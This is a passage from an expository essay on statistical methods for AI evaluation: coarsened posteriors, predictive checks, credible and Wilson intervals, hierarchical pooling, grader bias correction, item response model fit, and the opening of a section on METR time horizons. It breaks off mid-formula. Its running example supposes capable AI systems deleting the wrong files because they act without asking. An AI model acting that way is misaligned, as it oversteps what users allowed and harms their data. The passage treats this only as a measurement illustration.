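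The method also worked on real data. Miller and Dunson used it to sort blood cells into populations, with a model that wrongly assumes each population follows a normal distribution. In one sample of 23,377 cells, experts had found three populations, but the ordinary posterior typically had 13 sizeable clusters, because it used several normal distributions to fit each population. They chose α = 200 using six samples and tested it on six others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the experts, the ordinary posterior scored between 0.45 and 0.62, and the coarsened posterior between 0.67 and 0.998. One tolerance did not suit every sample, since an α of 500 would have raised the lowest coarsened score from 0.67 to 0.94.

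*On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2022) provides some theoretical support for this family of methods. It found that when the model may be misspecified, giving the likelihood suitably less weight brings the posterior closer to the true posterior, which may be impossible to calculate.

If α is too small, the intervals are needlessly wide and the posterior favours models that are too simple. Coarsening also does little to correct a biased estimate. If leaked questions raise an AI system's score from 85% to 92%, the coarsened posterior will still be centred near 92%.

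A more philosophical objection is that, unlike the usual rule for updating, coarsening makes the result depend on how the evaluator divides the data. With α = 100, two batches of 500 attempts would count as 167 attempts in total, compared with 91 for a single batch of 1,000. Miller and Dunson acknowledge this but reply that the evaluator has only partial information about the ideal results, and that Jeffrey conditionalization is a more general rule for updating on such information.

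### Checking the model against simulated data

All these methods compare candidates with each other, and the best of them may still fit badly. Gelman and Shalizi therefore argue that Bayesians should test the fitted model directly, using a *predictive check*:

1. Draw a parameter value from the posterior.
2. Simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one, using that value.
3. Calculate some statistic T, such as the number of successes, for the simulated dataset.
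4. Repeat many times, and see how often the simulated T is as extreme as the real one.

If the real T would be very unusual among the simulations, the model has failed to reproduce that feature of the data.

In the example with two candidates, 92 successes in 100 attempts would pass this check, since about 29% of simulated datasets would have 92 successes or fewer. But 920 successes in 1,000 attempts would fail, since fewer than one simulated dataset in 10,000 would have that few successes. The check therefore shows that the model fits poorly in the same case where the posterior gives a false hypothesis a probability of 99.99995%.

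The choice of T matters as much here as the choice of features does in Davies's method. In the earlier example, the AI system passed 920 of 1,000 tasks, but only 18 of the 50 that involved deleting files. If the evaluator's model assumes one success rate for all tasks and allows it to take any value, the posterior for that rate will be centred near 92%. If T is the total number of passes, the simulated totals will be near the real one, but the model was almost certain to pass this check because the evaluator fitted the rate to that same total. If T is the number of successful deletions, the simulations will give about 46 out of 50, and the real figure of 18 is incompatible with the model.

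Gelman and Shalizi assume that a model is false, so they want to learn how it fails. In a study of American voters, Gelman and his colleagues first allowed each state its own level of support for the Republicans but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs showed that the fitted curves did not match the survey responses, so they let the effect of income vary by state. They then found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They improved the model by checking it against the data, without calculating the probability that any particular model was true.

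Some Bayesians object that this kind of test is not part of Bayesian inference. The statistician Mark Schervish, whom Gelman and Shalizi quote, wrote that pure significance tests have "no role to play in the Bayesian framework". In his view, someone who is willing to consider other models should add them to the list, give them prior probabilities and update as usual. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody can list every distribution that might be correct. Adding "none of the above" doesn't help much, because someone would have to assign a probability to the results if none of the listed models is true, and that choice could substantially change all the other probabilities.

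They accept that their approach goes beyond Bayesian updating, and call it "non-Bayesian checking of Bayesian models". They treat a prior as a testable assumption that stabilises the estimates and need not express anyone's beliefs. Vassend considers this an admission of defeat, because it leaves the probabilities inside the model without a meaning.

Schervish is right that applying Bayes's rule never leads anyone to discard the whole list of candidate models. But an evaluator still needs to know whether the list is bad, and updating probabilities within it can't show that. Box had already recommended dividing the work in a similar way, using frequentist methods to identify a useful model and Bayesian methods to estimate its parameters.

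### Beliefs are idealised too

Some Bayesians think they can avoid the problem of false models. The statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that objective probabilities do not exist, so probabilities should describe a person's uncertainty. Hennig replies that a probability model of someone's beliefs is also an idealisation. Psychologists have found that people's judgments break the rules of probability. If the model instead describes how people ought to reason, it still depends on a prior that those rules do not determine.

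Most Bayesian models also assume *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the results doesn't affect their probability. In an example adapted from Hennig, an AI system passes 50 tasks in a row, fails 50, passes 50 and then fails 23. Anyone watching would expect it to fail the next one, perhaps because a tool keeps breaking. A Bayesian who assumed exchangeability and a flat prior can use only the totals, 100 passes and 73 failures, and must give the next task a 58% chance of success. Further updating will never correct the assumption, because the prior gave zero probability to any process in which order matters.

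Hennig accepts predictive checks, and suggests treating the prior as a model of how parameter values vary across similar situations. He admits that such a prior is very hard to test. In a standard analysis, a single parameter value produced all the data and nobody observes it exactly, so he puts the effective sample size for checking the prior at less than one. He therefore recommends trying other priors that fit the same background information, to see whether the conclusions change. An evaluator who estimates the abilities of 200 AI systems together has more evidence for checking the prior, because it has to describe 200 abilities instead of one.

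## Which approach works better on AI evaluation data?

Most published comparisons on AI evaluation data test how well methods work with few results, not how well they work when the evaluation model is false. With few results, the best frequentist and Bayesian intervals are almost the same. Only a few tests simulate a discrepancy, and in those, allowing for the discrepancy mattered more than whether the method was frequentist or Bayesian.

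### Small samples

Hard tasks are expensive to write and run, so many evaluations are small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a machine-learning benchmark with 75 tasks. It argues that evaluators should not use the textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, when they have fewer than a few hundred questions. That interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, and the approximation can be poor when there are few results.

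They recommend either the Wilson interval, which is frequentist, or a Bayesian credible interval with a flat prior. The Wilson interval contains every candidate success rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate instead of the observed one.

| Result | Textbook 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval | 95% credible interval, flat prior |
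|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% | 70% to 97% |
| 184 of 200 | 88% to 96% | 87% to 95% | 87% to 95% |

The textbook interval implies certainty in the first row and includes impossible values in the second. The other two intervals agree to the nearest percentage point in all three rows.

To measure how often each type of interval contains the true success rate, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Calculating the expected figure for smaller datasets under the same set-up gives about 87% for 30 questions, 77% for 10 and 50% for 3. The Wilson and credible intervals stayed close to 95% at every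 size, while bootstrap intervals were too narrow.

### Why the Bayesian intervals had to pass

Barring a programming or numerical error, the Bayesian intervals were bound to have the right coverage, because the simulation matched the method's assumptions. It drew the true rates from the same flat distribution that the method used as its prior, and it generated independent passes and fails. Among simulated datasets with 18 successes in 20, the true rates therefore follow the posterior exactly, and 95% of them lie inside the 95% credible interval. The same holds for every other number of successes. The simulation did test the textbook, bootstrap and Wilson intervals, but only on how they handle sampling error.

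An interval can contain the true success rate 95% of the time on average and still do badly at particular rates. Suppose an AI system fails one task in 1,000 and an evaluator gives it ten tasks. If it passes all ten, the credible interval runs from 71.5% to 99.8%, which excludes the true rate of 99.9%. Any failure moves the interval lower, so it never contains the true rate. The Wilson interval contains it about 99% of the time. The credible interval misses because it cuts 2.5% off each end of the posterior, and a Bayesian could avoid this here by cutting 5% off the lower end alone. An evaluator who cares about rare failures should check how an interval performs at success rates near 100%, since the average over all rates is a poor guide to them.

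Bowyer and colleagues tested some false priors by drawing the true rates from three narrower distributions, centred near 50%, 83% and 17%, while the Bayesian method kept its flat prior. The credible intervals were too wide, though the problem faded fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. This is a mild test, because data easily outweigh a flat prior, whereas a confident but wrong prior can cause much larger errors.

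### Sharing information between groups of tasks

Hierarchical models use such priors to share information between groups of tasks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a hierarchical framework from the UK AI Security Institute and recommends it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The framework assumes that the success rates of different groups come from a common distribution, so it pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly for the groups with the least data. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

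Luettgau and colleagues compare their method with t-tests and standard errors on real results. Nobody knows the AI systems' true success rates, so the comparison cannot show which method was right more often. The researchers conclude that standard errors understate the uncertainty because their own intervals are wider. But they compare 95% intervals with single standard errors, and an estimate plus or minus one standard error is only about a 68% interval. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their 95% interval was 44% to 49% on 1,257 coding questions and 83% to 85% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Textbook 95% intervals would be about 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%.

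The overall scores differ more. Counting every question equally gives about 78%, because 84% of the questions test reasoning. HiBayES puts the overall score halfway between the two domains, with an interval that spans both. The two scores estimate different quantities. The first estimates the success rate on this mix of questions, and the second estimates the average over a population of domains from which coding and reasoning are a sample of two. An evaluator interested only in these two domains could average their scores, which gives 65.5% and a textbook interval of about 64% to 67%.

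With less data, the prior could have determined the result. It gives only about a 2% chance that two domains differ by more than ten percentage points. The actual difference was 37 points, and thousands of questions provided enough data to outweigh the prior. If each domain had instead had 20 questions, and the system had passed 9 in one and 17 in the other, the raw scores would have been 45% and 85%. By a rough calculation, the hierarchical model would have put both domains near 64%, about two points apart. Luettgau and colleagues advise evaluators to check what a prior implies before they use it, which would reveal this problem.

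Partial pooling can also mislead when there are many groups and one is unlike the rest. Suppose an AI system passes 92% of most kinds of task but only 35% of tasks that involve deleting files, and that it passes 4 of 10 deletion tasks in the evaluation. If the other groups lead the model to give the general pattern as much weight as ten attempts, its estimate for deletion tasks is

(0.92 × 10 + 4) / (10 + 10) = 66%

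with a 95% credible interval of about 45% to 85%. The Wilson interval from the ten deletion tasks alone is much wider, from 17% to 69%, but it contains the true rate. For most groups, pooling would improve the estimate by discounting lucky and unlucky runs. An evaluator who cares about the average error across groups should probably pool, while one who cares about the largest error should be more careful.

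Luettgau and colleagues also propose concluding that two AI systems perform equally well if one system's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unreliable with few data points. If one system passes 5 of 10 tasks and another passes 600 of 1,000, their credible intervals are about 23% to 77% and 57% to 63%. The second interval lies inside the first, but the true pass rates could easily differ by 20 points. An equivalence test with a stated tolerance would correctly be inconclusive.

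Luettgau and colleagues found a discrepancy between a common evaluation model, the binomial, and results on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Systems usually passed every attempt at a task or failed every attempt. A beta-binomial model, which allows extra variation in success rates between tasks, predicted the results better than the binomial, according to a standard estimate of predictive accuracy. The researchers therefore recommend it for agent evaluations. This comparison shows only that it is the better of the two models, and their worked examples omit posterior predictive checks.

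### Narrower intervals from extra assumptions

NIST compared three ways of calculating intervals for 22 AI systems on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The simplest averages the scores over questions and uses the textbook standard error. The second, which NIST calls regression-free, also averages the scores but uses repeated attempts at each question. The third fits a mixed model, which is closely related to the item response model and treats question difficulties as draws from a common distribution, usually a normal one.

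Repeated attempts help because they average out a system's inconsistency on the same question, though not the differences between questions. Suppose a system averages 80% on 200 questions, so the variance of a single result is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Of this, let 0.10 come from differences between questions and 0.06 from inconsistency on the same question. The standard errors are

one attempt per question, generalized accuracy: √(0.16 / 200) = 2.8 points

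ten attempts per question, generalized accuracy: √((0.10 + 0.06 / 10) / 200) = 2.3 points

ten attempts per question, benchmark accuracy: √((0.06 / 10) / 200) = 0.5 points

An evaluator can make the error in benchmark accuracy as small as they like by running more attempts at each question, but they can reduce the error in generalized accuracy below √(0.10 / 200), or 2.2 percentage points, only by adding questions.

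For generalized accuracy, NIST found that the simple average gave the widest intervals, the regression-free method narrower ones and the mixed model the narrowest, with similar estimates from all three. The mixed model needs more assumptions about the benchmark, and NIST claims the advantage only for mixed models that are "well specified". If the real difficulties do not follow the assumed distribution, the narrower interval may understate the uncertainty. Real results cannot show whether it does, because nobody knows the 22 systems' true generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues also report correct estimates in a simulation, but they too limit their conclusion to well-specified models.

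Mixed models offer some ways to check their assumptions and can reveal differences that an average hides. A set of AI systems scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. On the table questions, the systems were more consistent from one attempt to the next, but their success varied more between questions. By the formulas above, extra attempts would help more with the fallacy task, and extra questions would help more with the table task.

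### Choosing methods by simulation

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), which introduces the software package evalstats, makes a broader comparison. Arawjo simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and three kinds of score: pass or fail, a number between 0 and 1, and a rating from 1 to 5. Some data came from invented distributions, including deliberately awkward ones with many zeros. The rest were small random samples from large sets of real benchmark results. Such data need not follow any method's assumptions, so this is a harder test than simulating from one method's own model.

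The Wilson interval performed best for a single success rate. For comparing two AI systems on the same pass-or-fail tasks, a frequentist interval by Douglas Bonett and Robert Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, which deteriorated beyond about 125 tasks. The cause may be computational, because the Bayesian method draws 10,000 possible parameter values from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data, and fewer draws fit well enough to count as the number of tasks grows. Bootstrap intervals were overconfident nearly everywhere, and on paired pass-or-fail results none reached 95% coverage even with 100 tasks.

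Arawjo adopts a frequentist framing, mainly for practical reasons. The default methods in the evalstats package are chosen for their performance in repeated simulations. The package also supports p-values and familiar tests because many researchers and publication venues expect them. It isn't strictly frequentist, since it uses a Bayesian method for differences between paired ratings from 1 to 5 and labels the resulting credible interval a confidence interval.

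One demonstration uses real results from eight prompts for sorting customer-support messages. Arawjo treated the scores on 120 messages as the truth and repeatedly drew 20 of them. Picking the highest-scoring prompt in a draw was wrong 43% of the time. Ordinary bootstrap intervals for the differences between prompts contained the true difference on only 88% of draws. The package's intervals, which allow for all 28 comparisons at once, missed at least one true difference in only 0.6% of draws. But they were so wide that they ruled out the worst prompt only 3% of the time. With 80 messages per draw, they ruled it out 97% of the time.

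### What happened when the model was false

Bowyer and colleagues simulated one important discrepancy, dependence between related questions. They grouped questions into clusters, such as several questions about the same passage of text, and gave each cluster its own success rate. A parameter d controlled how much these rates differed between clusters, and the correlation between two results in the same cluster was 1 / (1 + d). The average value of d in the simulation was 1, which gives a correlation of 0.5.

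Every method that ignored the clusters, including the Bayesian one that had worked well with independent questions, failed to achieve the right coverage across sample sizes. In the earlier example of 20 task families, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true average in about 69% of evaluations, and a flat-prior credible interval that ignored the families would do no better.

Only a Bayesian model with clusters achieved the right coverage at all sample sizes. But it assumed the same process that generated the data, so its coverage was again bound to be right. The frequentist alternative was the textbook interval with clustered standard errors, a form of robust standard error. These allow for the clusters but depend on a large-sample approximation, and with few questions the intervals fell short of their stated coverage. The simulation therefore shows that ignoring clusters is harmful under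 either approach. It is weaker evidence that Bayesian methods would do better when evaluators don't know what the clusters are.

Arawjo simulated a different discrepancy, in which a biased grader treats two equally good conditions differently. Many researchers use a language model to grade answers, check that it mostly agrees with human graders, and then analyse its scores as if they were correct. For ratings from 1 to 5, the risk of finding a false difference between the conditions peaked when the agreement between grader and humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Closer agreement can raise this risk because the grader adds less random noise, which makes a small bias towards one condition easier to detect. For pass-or-fail results, higher agreement lowered the risk, though an agreement of 0.81 still gave false differences about 37% of the time in one set of simulations.

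Prediction-powered inference, a frequentist method, corrects such a bias with a random sample of human grades. In its simplest form,

corrected rate = grader's rate on all answers + average of (human grade − grader's grade) on the sample

Suppose a lenient grader passes 500 of 1,000 independent answers, a rate of 50%, when the real rate is 42%. The textbook interval is 47% to 53%. If people regrade 100 answers at random and find that the grader wrongly passed eight and wrongly failed none, the corrected rate is 50% − 8% = 42%, with an interval of about 36% to 48%. The 100 human grades alone would give a wider interval, roughly 32% to 52%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0.84 between the grader and the people in this example, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect".

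In Arawjo's simulations, nine tests corrected this way kept their false-positive rates near 5%. The simulations covered 2,046 combinations of bias, noise and sample size for each test, about 3.7 million analyses in total. The correction also worked in an example with invented data, where a grader rewarded long answers and a new instruction made the answers shorter but better. The true improvement was 1.5 points out of 25, but the grader's scores showed a difference of −0.08 points (interval −1.15 to 0.98). Correcting them with 15 human grades per condition gave an improvement of 1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32).

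The correction requires accurate human grades and a random choice of answers to regrade, but not knowledge of how the grader errs. It performed worse in the simulation when the answers were not chosen at random. A Bayesian could use the same human grades by adding the grader's error rates to the evaluation model, so the correction's success is not evidence against Bayesian methods. Both approaches need human grades because these contain information about the grader's bias that its own scores lack.

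### A fair test under discrepancy

A fair comparison would give both approaches the same information and then generate data that neither assumed. One design would be:

1. Collect a large bank of unpublished tasks, with many attempts at each and careful human grading. The average success rate over the bank is the target quantity.
2. Draw small evaluations from it, and add a discrepancy of known size, such as related tasks, leaked answers, a lenient grader or one group that behaves unlike the others.
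3. Analyse each evaluation with frequentist and Bayesian versions of the same evaluation model. Include versions that ignore the discrepancy and versions that allow for it, and fix the priors before seeing any results.
4. Report how often each interval contains the target quantity, how wide it is and what its errors would cost, separately for each success rate and each size of discrepancy.

Step 3 matters because a model with clusters will easily beat one without them, whichever of the two is Bayesian and whichever is frequentist. The test should also include methods for unknown discrepancies, such as coarsened posteriors and the adequate bootstrap. It should vary the number of groups from two or three to several dozen, since partial pooling depends heavily on the prior when there are few groups. The worst results should be reported too, because averages over all conditions would hide the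 failures that matter most.

An evaluator can already run a small version of this test by hiding most of a large benchmark's results and checking how often intervals computed from the rest contain the full average. Arawjo's demonstration with 120 messages does this. The small version can detect intervals that are too narrow, but not an error that affects the whole benchmark, such as a grader that is lenient on every answer.

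## How well do item response models fit the results of AI systems?

Item response models fit AI results acceptably on several benchmarks by the usual standard in psychometrics (the study of mental measurement). But the study with the best evidence for this first removed many of the questions likely to fit badly, and the usual standard does not depend on what the evaluation is for.

### A tolerance set by custom

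The standard is a fit index called the root mean square error of approximation, or RMSEA. For item response models, researchers can calculate it from a statistic called M₂, which compares the fitted model's predictions with the share of AI systems that passed each item and the share that passed both items in each pair. If the model is true, M₂ will on average equal its degrees of freedom (df), the number of shares compared minus the number of parameters estimated. With N AI systems,

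RMSEA = √((M₂ − df) / (N × df))

or zero if M₂ is smaller than df. For a model with a fixed discrepancy, M₂ grows as AI systems are added, and dividing by N cancels that growth.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* gives the customary cut-offs. An RMSEA below 0.05 is a good fit, 0.05 to 0.08 acceptable, 0.08 to 0.10 marginal, and anything higher poor. These cut-offs are tolerances like the ones Hodges and Lehmann proposed, because a model known to be false can still pass. Suppose an evaluator fits a model with three parameters per item to 3,000 AI systems' results on 100 items. There are 5,050 shares to compare and 300 parameters, so df is 4,750. An ordinary 5% test would reject the model if M₂ exceeded about 4,900, but the RMSEA would count as good until M₂ reached about 40,000.

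The cut-offs are conventions, and nothing in the formula favours 0.05 over 0.03 or 0.07. They also don't correspond to any fixed error in a success rate. For the simplest model, which predicts one fixed success rate p, the index in a large sample is the gap between the real and predicted rates divided by √(p(1 − p)). A gap of three percentage points gives 0.14 if the prediction is 95% and 0.06 if it is 50%, so the same error is rated poor in the first case and acceptable in the second. A prediction of 95% that was five points too high would still lead the company that loses $9 on each failed task to the right decision, but the index would be 0.23, far into the poor range.

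A model can also have a good RMSEA despite a serious local error. A test with 100 items has 4,950 pairs of items, and RMSEA averages over all of them, so a few closely related questions barely affect it.

### Fit on five benchmarks

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* introduces ATLAS, a method that gives each AI system the questions most informative about its ability. ATLAS needs good estimates of the questions' difficulty and discrimination to choose well, so the researchers first checked how well the item response model fit. They fitted a three-parameter model, which includes a floor for guessing, to the results of more than 3,000 language models on a public leaderboard.

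They also calculated RMSEA for TinyBenchmarks and MetaBench, two earlier projects that use item response models to shorten benchmarks. Neither had reported any measure of fit.

| Benchmark | MetaBench | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 0.052, acceptable | 0.057, acceptable |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.139, poor | 0.069, acceptable |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.050, good | 0.048, good |
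| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.042, good | 0.044, good |
| ARC (school science) | 0.081, marginal | 0.060, acceptable |

MetaBench fits slightly better on two benchmarks and much worse on TruthfulQA, which an earlier study of leaderboards had found to measure something distinct.

For TinyBenchmarks, the values run from 364 to 647. ATLAS attributes these to TinyBenchmarks' attempt to estimate up to 15 abilities per AI system from only 395 systems. Values thousands of times the cut-off suggest that the calculation broke down, or that the model gave almost no probability to some results that occurred. They indicate a serious problem but don't reliably measure its size.

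ATLAS's own figures cover only a selected set of questions. Before fitting the model, the researchers removed questions that more than 95% of AI systems passed, and questions on which success correlated below 0.1 with the total score. The second rule removes questions that strong systems fail as often as weak ones, and a model in which success rises with ability would fit many of those badly. This filtering is sensible for building an efficient test, but the good fit that results does not show that the model fits the original benchmarks.

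### Four theories fitted to the same results

Several statistical models may fit the same results about equally well and still support different conclusions. Jo and Wilson compared the average score, the item response model and two other theories of capability on seven language models and eight tasks.

One was a cognitive diagnostic model, which gives each AI system a set of separate skills and requires the evaluator to specify which skills each question needs. In the basic version that Jo and Wilson started from, a system with all the required skills answers correctly unless it slips, and any other system answers incorrectly unless it guesses right. If the chance of guessing right is 25%, a system with only one of two required skills answers correctly a quarter of the time, however good it is at that skill. Jo and Wilson changed the model to let systems have skills to different degrees.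 The other, a Bayesian network of skills, also lets skills depend on each other, so evidence about one changes the estimate of another.

They added the effect of wording to each theory, as in their amended equation for classical test theory. The item response model became

result = σ(ability − difficulty) + effect of wording + random error

To separate this effect from a question's difficulty, Jo and Wilson used benchmarks with many rewordings of each question and assumed that the effect averages zero over all the natural ways of asking the question. But if the available rewordings all share a style that raises an AI system's success rate by five points, the estimated capability will be too high under all four theories.

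The average score and the item response model could rank the same AI system first but differ on the size of its lead. On one word-classification task, a Qwen system's lead was much larger under the item response model because the system had done well on the harder questions.

The two skill-based models, the cognitive diagnostic model and the network, mostly agreed but differed markedly on social reasoning. The AI systems did badly at recommending films and better at recognising sarcasm. The cognitive diagnostic model could attribute the poor film results only to weak social reasoning. The network also included world knowledge as a skill and could attribute much of the poor performance to that, so it gave higher scores for social reasoning. A developer trying to improve the film recommendations would choose different training material depending on which model they believed.

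Jo and Wilson conclude that no theory is strictly better than the others. The theories define capability differently, so their scores are not directly comparable. They also require different information. An average needs only the results, while an item response model needs estimates of each question's difficulty but then works with fewer questions. For the skill-based theories, someone has to decide in advance which skills each question tests.

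One theory may still be better than another for a particular purpose. If the AI systems lack world knowledge, they should do well on social questions that don't require any and badly on factual questions about films. An evaluator could write both kinds of questions and see which theory predicts the results better. Jo and Wilson wanted to show that the choice of theory affects the conclusions, and did not try to find out which theory is correct.

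### The wrong curve and the right ranking

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, tested whether a model with a wrong formula could still rank AI systems. Their model estimates a system's ability from whether it answered correctly and how many tokens (short pieces of text) it wrote while reasoning. It models correctness with the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic one, and it assumes the token counts follow a log-normal distribution.

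In the test, they simulated correct and incorrect answers from the logistic curve and lengths from a different distribution, the Poisson, so both parts of the model were false. Each simulation had 50 questions and 100, 200 or 500 AI systems, and they ran 200 simulations of each size. They judged the estimates by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimated order matches the true order exactly. They chose this measure because using the wrong curve typically changes the scale of the estimates by an unknown constant but not their order, and because people who evaluate language models care more about rankings than about absolute abilities.

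The false model ranked the AI systems more accurately than an ordinary item response model with the correct logistic curve, at every sample size.

The false model had an advantage because it used the reasoning lengths, which the correct model did not have. In the simulation, ability and speed had a strong correlation of −0.8, so the lengths were a valuable second source of information about ability. Xu and colleagues also think that numerical approximations in the software hurt the correct model's results. The extra data outweighed the false model's errors, but the simulation cannot show how much harm the wrong curve did. Fitting both curves to the same answers, without the lengths, would isolate that effect. It would probably be small, since the two curves are nearly the same except for very easy and very hard questions.

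A rank correlation is also unaffected by errors that preserve the order. Abilities of 0, 1 and 2 have the same ranking as abilities of 0, 1 and 20. In the earlier example of dangerous tasks, the evaluation model had a rank correlation of 1 but led to the wrong decision about system B. A high rank correlation is therefore evidence that a model is adequate for ranking AI systems, but not that it is adequate for comparing a system with a threshold.

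Ability estimates can be higher or lower depending on how evaluators record answers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* compared two sets of records for 22 AI systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. One set contained the probability each system gave to the correct option, and the other contained only whether its answer was correct. With the same item parameters, the second set tended to give higher ability estimates. For example, a system that gives the correct option a probability of 60% on every question would average 60% in the first set and score 100% in the second.

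The choice of model can also change rankings. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, one Qwen system solved 15 problems and another solved 14. The ordinary item response model ranked the first system higher, but Xu and colleagues' model ranked the second higher because its reasoning was longer (5,922 tokens on average, compared with 5,168) and stronger systems generally write more. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some AI systems reason at length and still get the answer wrong, which would violate the assumption that length has the same relationship to ability in every system.

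They also compared the two models' predictions on questions not used to estimate each system's ability. The mean absolute error was 0.18 for their model and 0.27 for the ordinary one. But this measure can reward overconfidence. If a system has a 70% chance of success, predicting 70% gives an average error of 0.42, while predicting 100% gives 0.30. The lower error suggests that the reasoning lengths help separate passes from failures, but not that the predicted probabilities are accurate.

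### Bad model or bad question?

When strong AI systems fail a question that weak ones pass, the model of ability may be wrong, or the answer key may be. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this kind of misfit to search for wrong answer keys. They collected the answers of 114 AI systems to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks and fitted a four-parameter model,

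P(success) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where c is the floor and d is a ceiling, the chance that an arbitrarily strong system would match the answer key. They then fitted each question twice more, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0. With a ceiling of 0, the chance of matching the key falls as ability rises, which is what one would expect if the key were wrong. The method flags a question if this second version fits better.

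The method flagged 874 questions, and 81% of them had either a wrong answer key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the questions it did not flag. Of the 200 flagged questions with the strongest signal, 95% had a wrong key. Some errors came from rules for generating labels automatically, and others were copied from older benchmarks. One question asked for an angle in a triangle, and both the answer marked correct and the answer marked incorrect gave the right figure of 37°.

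These percentages depend on the judgment of other AI systems. Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 combine several strong systems' opinions to decide which answer keys were wrong. If strong systems share a misconception, they will fail a question that tests it and then agree that its key is wrong. Land and Bikel note that a low ceiling may mean the question is ambiguous or too hard for the best current systems.

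Misfit can also reveal something about an individual AI system. One reward model (a system trained to score other systems' answers) agreed with 78% of the answer keys that the method identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar systems. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them.

Changing the group of AI systems helps distinguish a bad question from a bad statistical model. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked six AI systems by overall performance on a benchmark and gave each system 20 attempts at every question. They flagged a question if the success rate on it fell significantly (at the 5% level) as overall performance rose. On GSM8K, they flagged 3.8% of questions when the systems came from one Qwen family, 8.9% when they came from a newer Qwen family and 28.1% when they came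 from a mixture of families.

The questions and answer keys were the same each time, so wrong keys cannot explain most of the increase. More likely, systems from different families have different strengths, and no single ranking of them fits all the questions. The 3.8% is not evidence of bad questions, since a test at the 5% level can wrongly flag up to 5% of good ones. On GPQA's science questions, the share flagged was between 48% and 58% for all three groups. That consistency could mean that many of the questions are flawed, or that weak systems guess and are right a quarter of the time while slightly stronger ones choose a tempting wrong answer. Hu and colleagues say that a flag shows only that someone should look at the question.

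Removing flagged questions without reading them would improve the fit but could make the evaluation worse. Suppose more capable AI systems are more likely to delete the wrong files, because they act without asking. Scores on the tasks that reveal this would fall as ability rises, so a filter like the one used for ATLAS would remove them. A model with a single ability would then fit the remaining tasks very well, but the evaluator would have lost the evidence that more capable systems are more likely to make this mistake.

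### Is one ability enough?

Jo and Wilson cite research by Ilić and Gignac that suggests a single general factor may explain language models' results across many tests. Even if it does, a single ability may be inadequate for predicting success in a particular subject.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* lets each AI system have a different ability in each MMLU subject and tests whether one ability per subject is enough. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of questions that accounts for the most variation between AI systems, then the next such combination, and so on. A dominant first component suggests that one ability is enough. The first component stood out more clearly in high school psychology than in abstract algebra.

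The item response results show a similar contrast. If an AI system has a 50% chance of passing a question with the average discrimination for its subject, a rise of one standard deviation in its ability would increase that chance to about 96% in psychology but only 57% in algebra. Of the 100 algebra questions, 46 had no discrimination.

This doesn't necessarily mean that algebra requires several abilities. Most of the results came from an archived leaderboard of open models, and the difficulty of the typical algebra question was about two standard deviations above the average system's ability. If most of the systems were guessing, no statistical model could detect much difference in ability between them. A model with a single ability might fit results on the same questions well if the evaluator tested stronger systems.

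The study also found signs that families of systems differ. On questions about high school government and politics, systems with the same average probability of a correct answer had noticeably different ability estimates, and systems derived from Mistral's language models mostly lay on a separate curve relating the two. The curves nearly merged when the researchers gave more weight to questions with higher discrimination. They point out that the method of estimating ability makes the ability estimate and the weighted average agree almost automatically, so the merging is not evidence that the families are alike.

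A more informative check would be to estimate each system's ability from half of the questions and predict its results on the other half. If one family of systems repeatedly did better than predicted on the same topics, a single ability would not be enough to predict results on those topics, even if RMSEA were below 0.05.

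## What does METR's time horizon show about a useful but false model?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit, measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. Its chart of these time horizons is probably the best-known result in AI evaluation. The statistical model behind the chart is false in several ways, most of which METR has documented. The model is adequate for estimating how fast horizons have grown over several years, but much less adequate for estimating the horizon of the best current system.

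### From task results to a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and later enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, belong to about 80 families, and take people from one second to more than 20 hours. To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no usable measurement, so METR uses an expert's estimate for them.

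Each AI system typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits the curve

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

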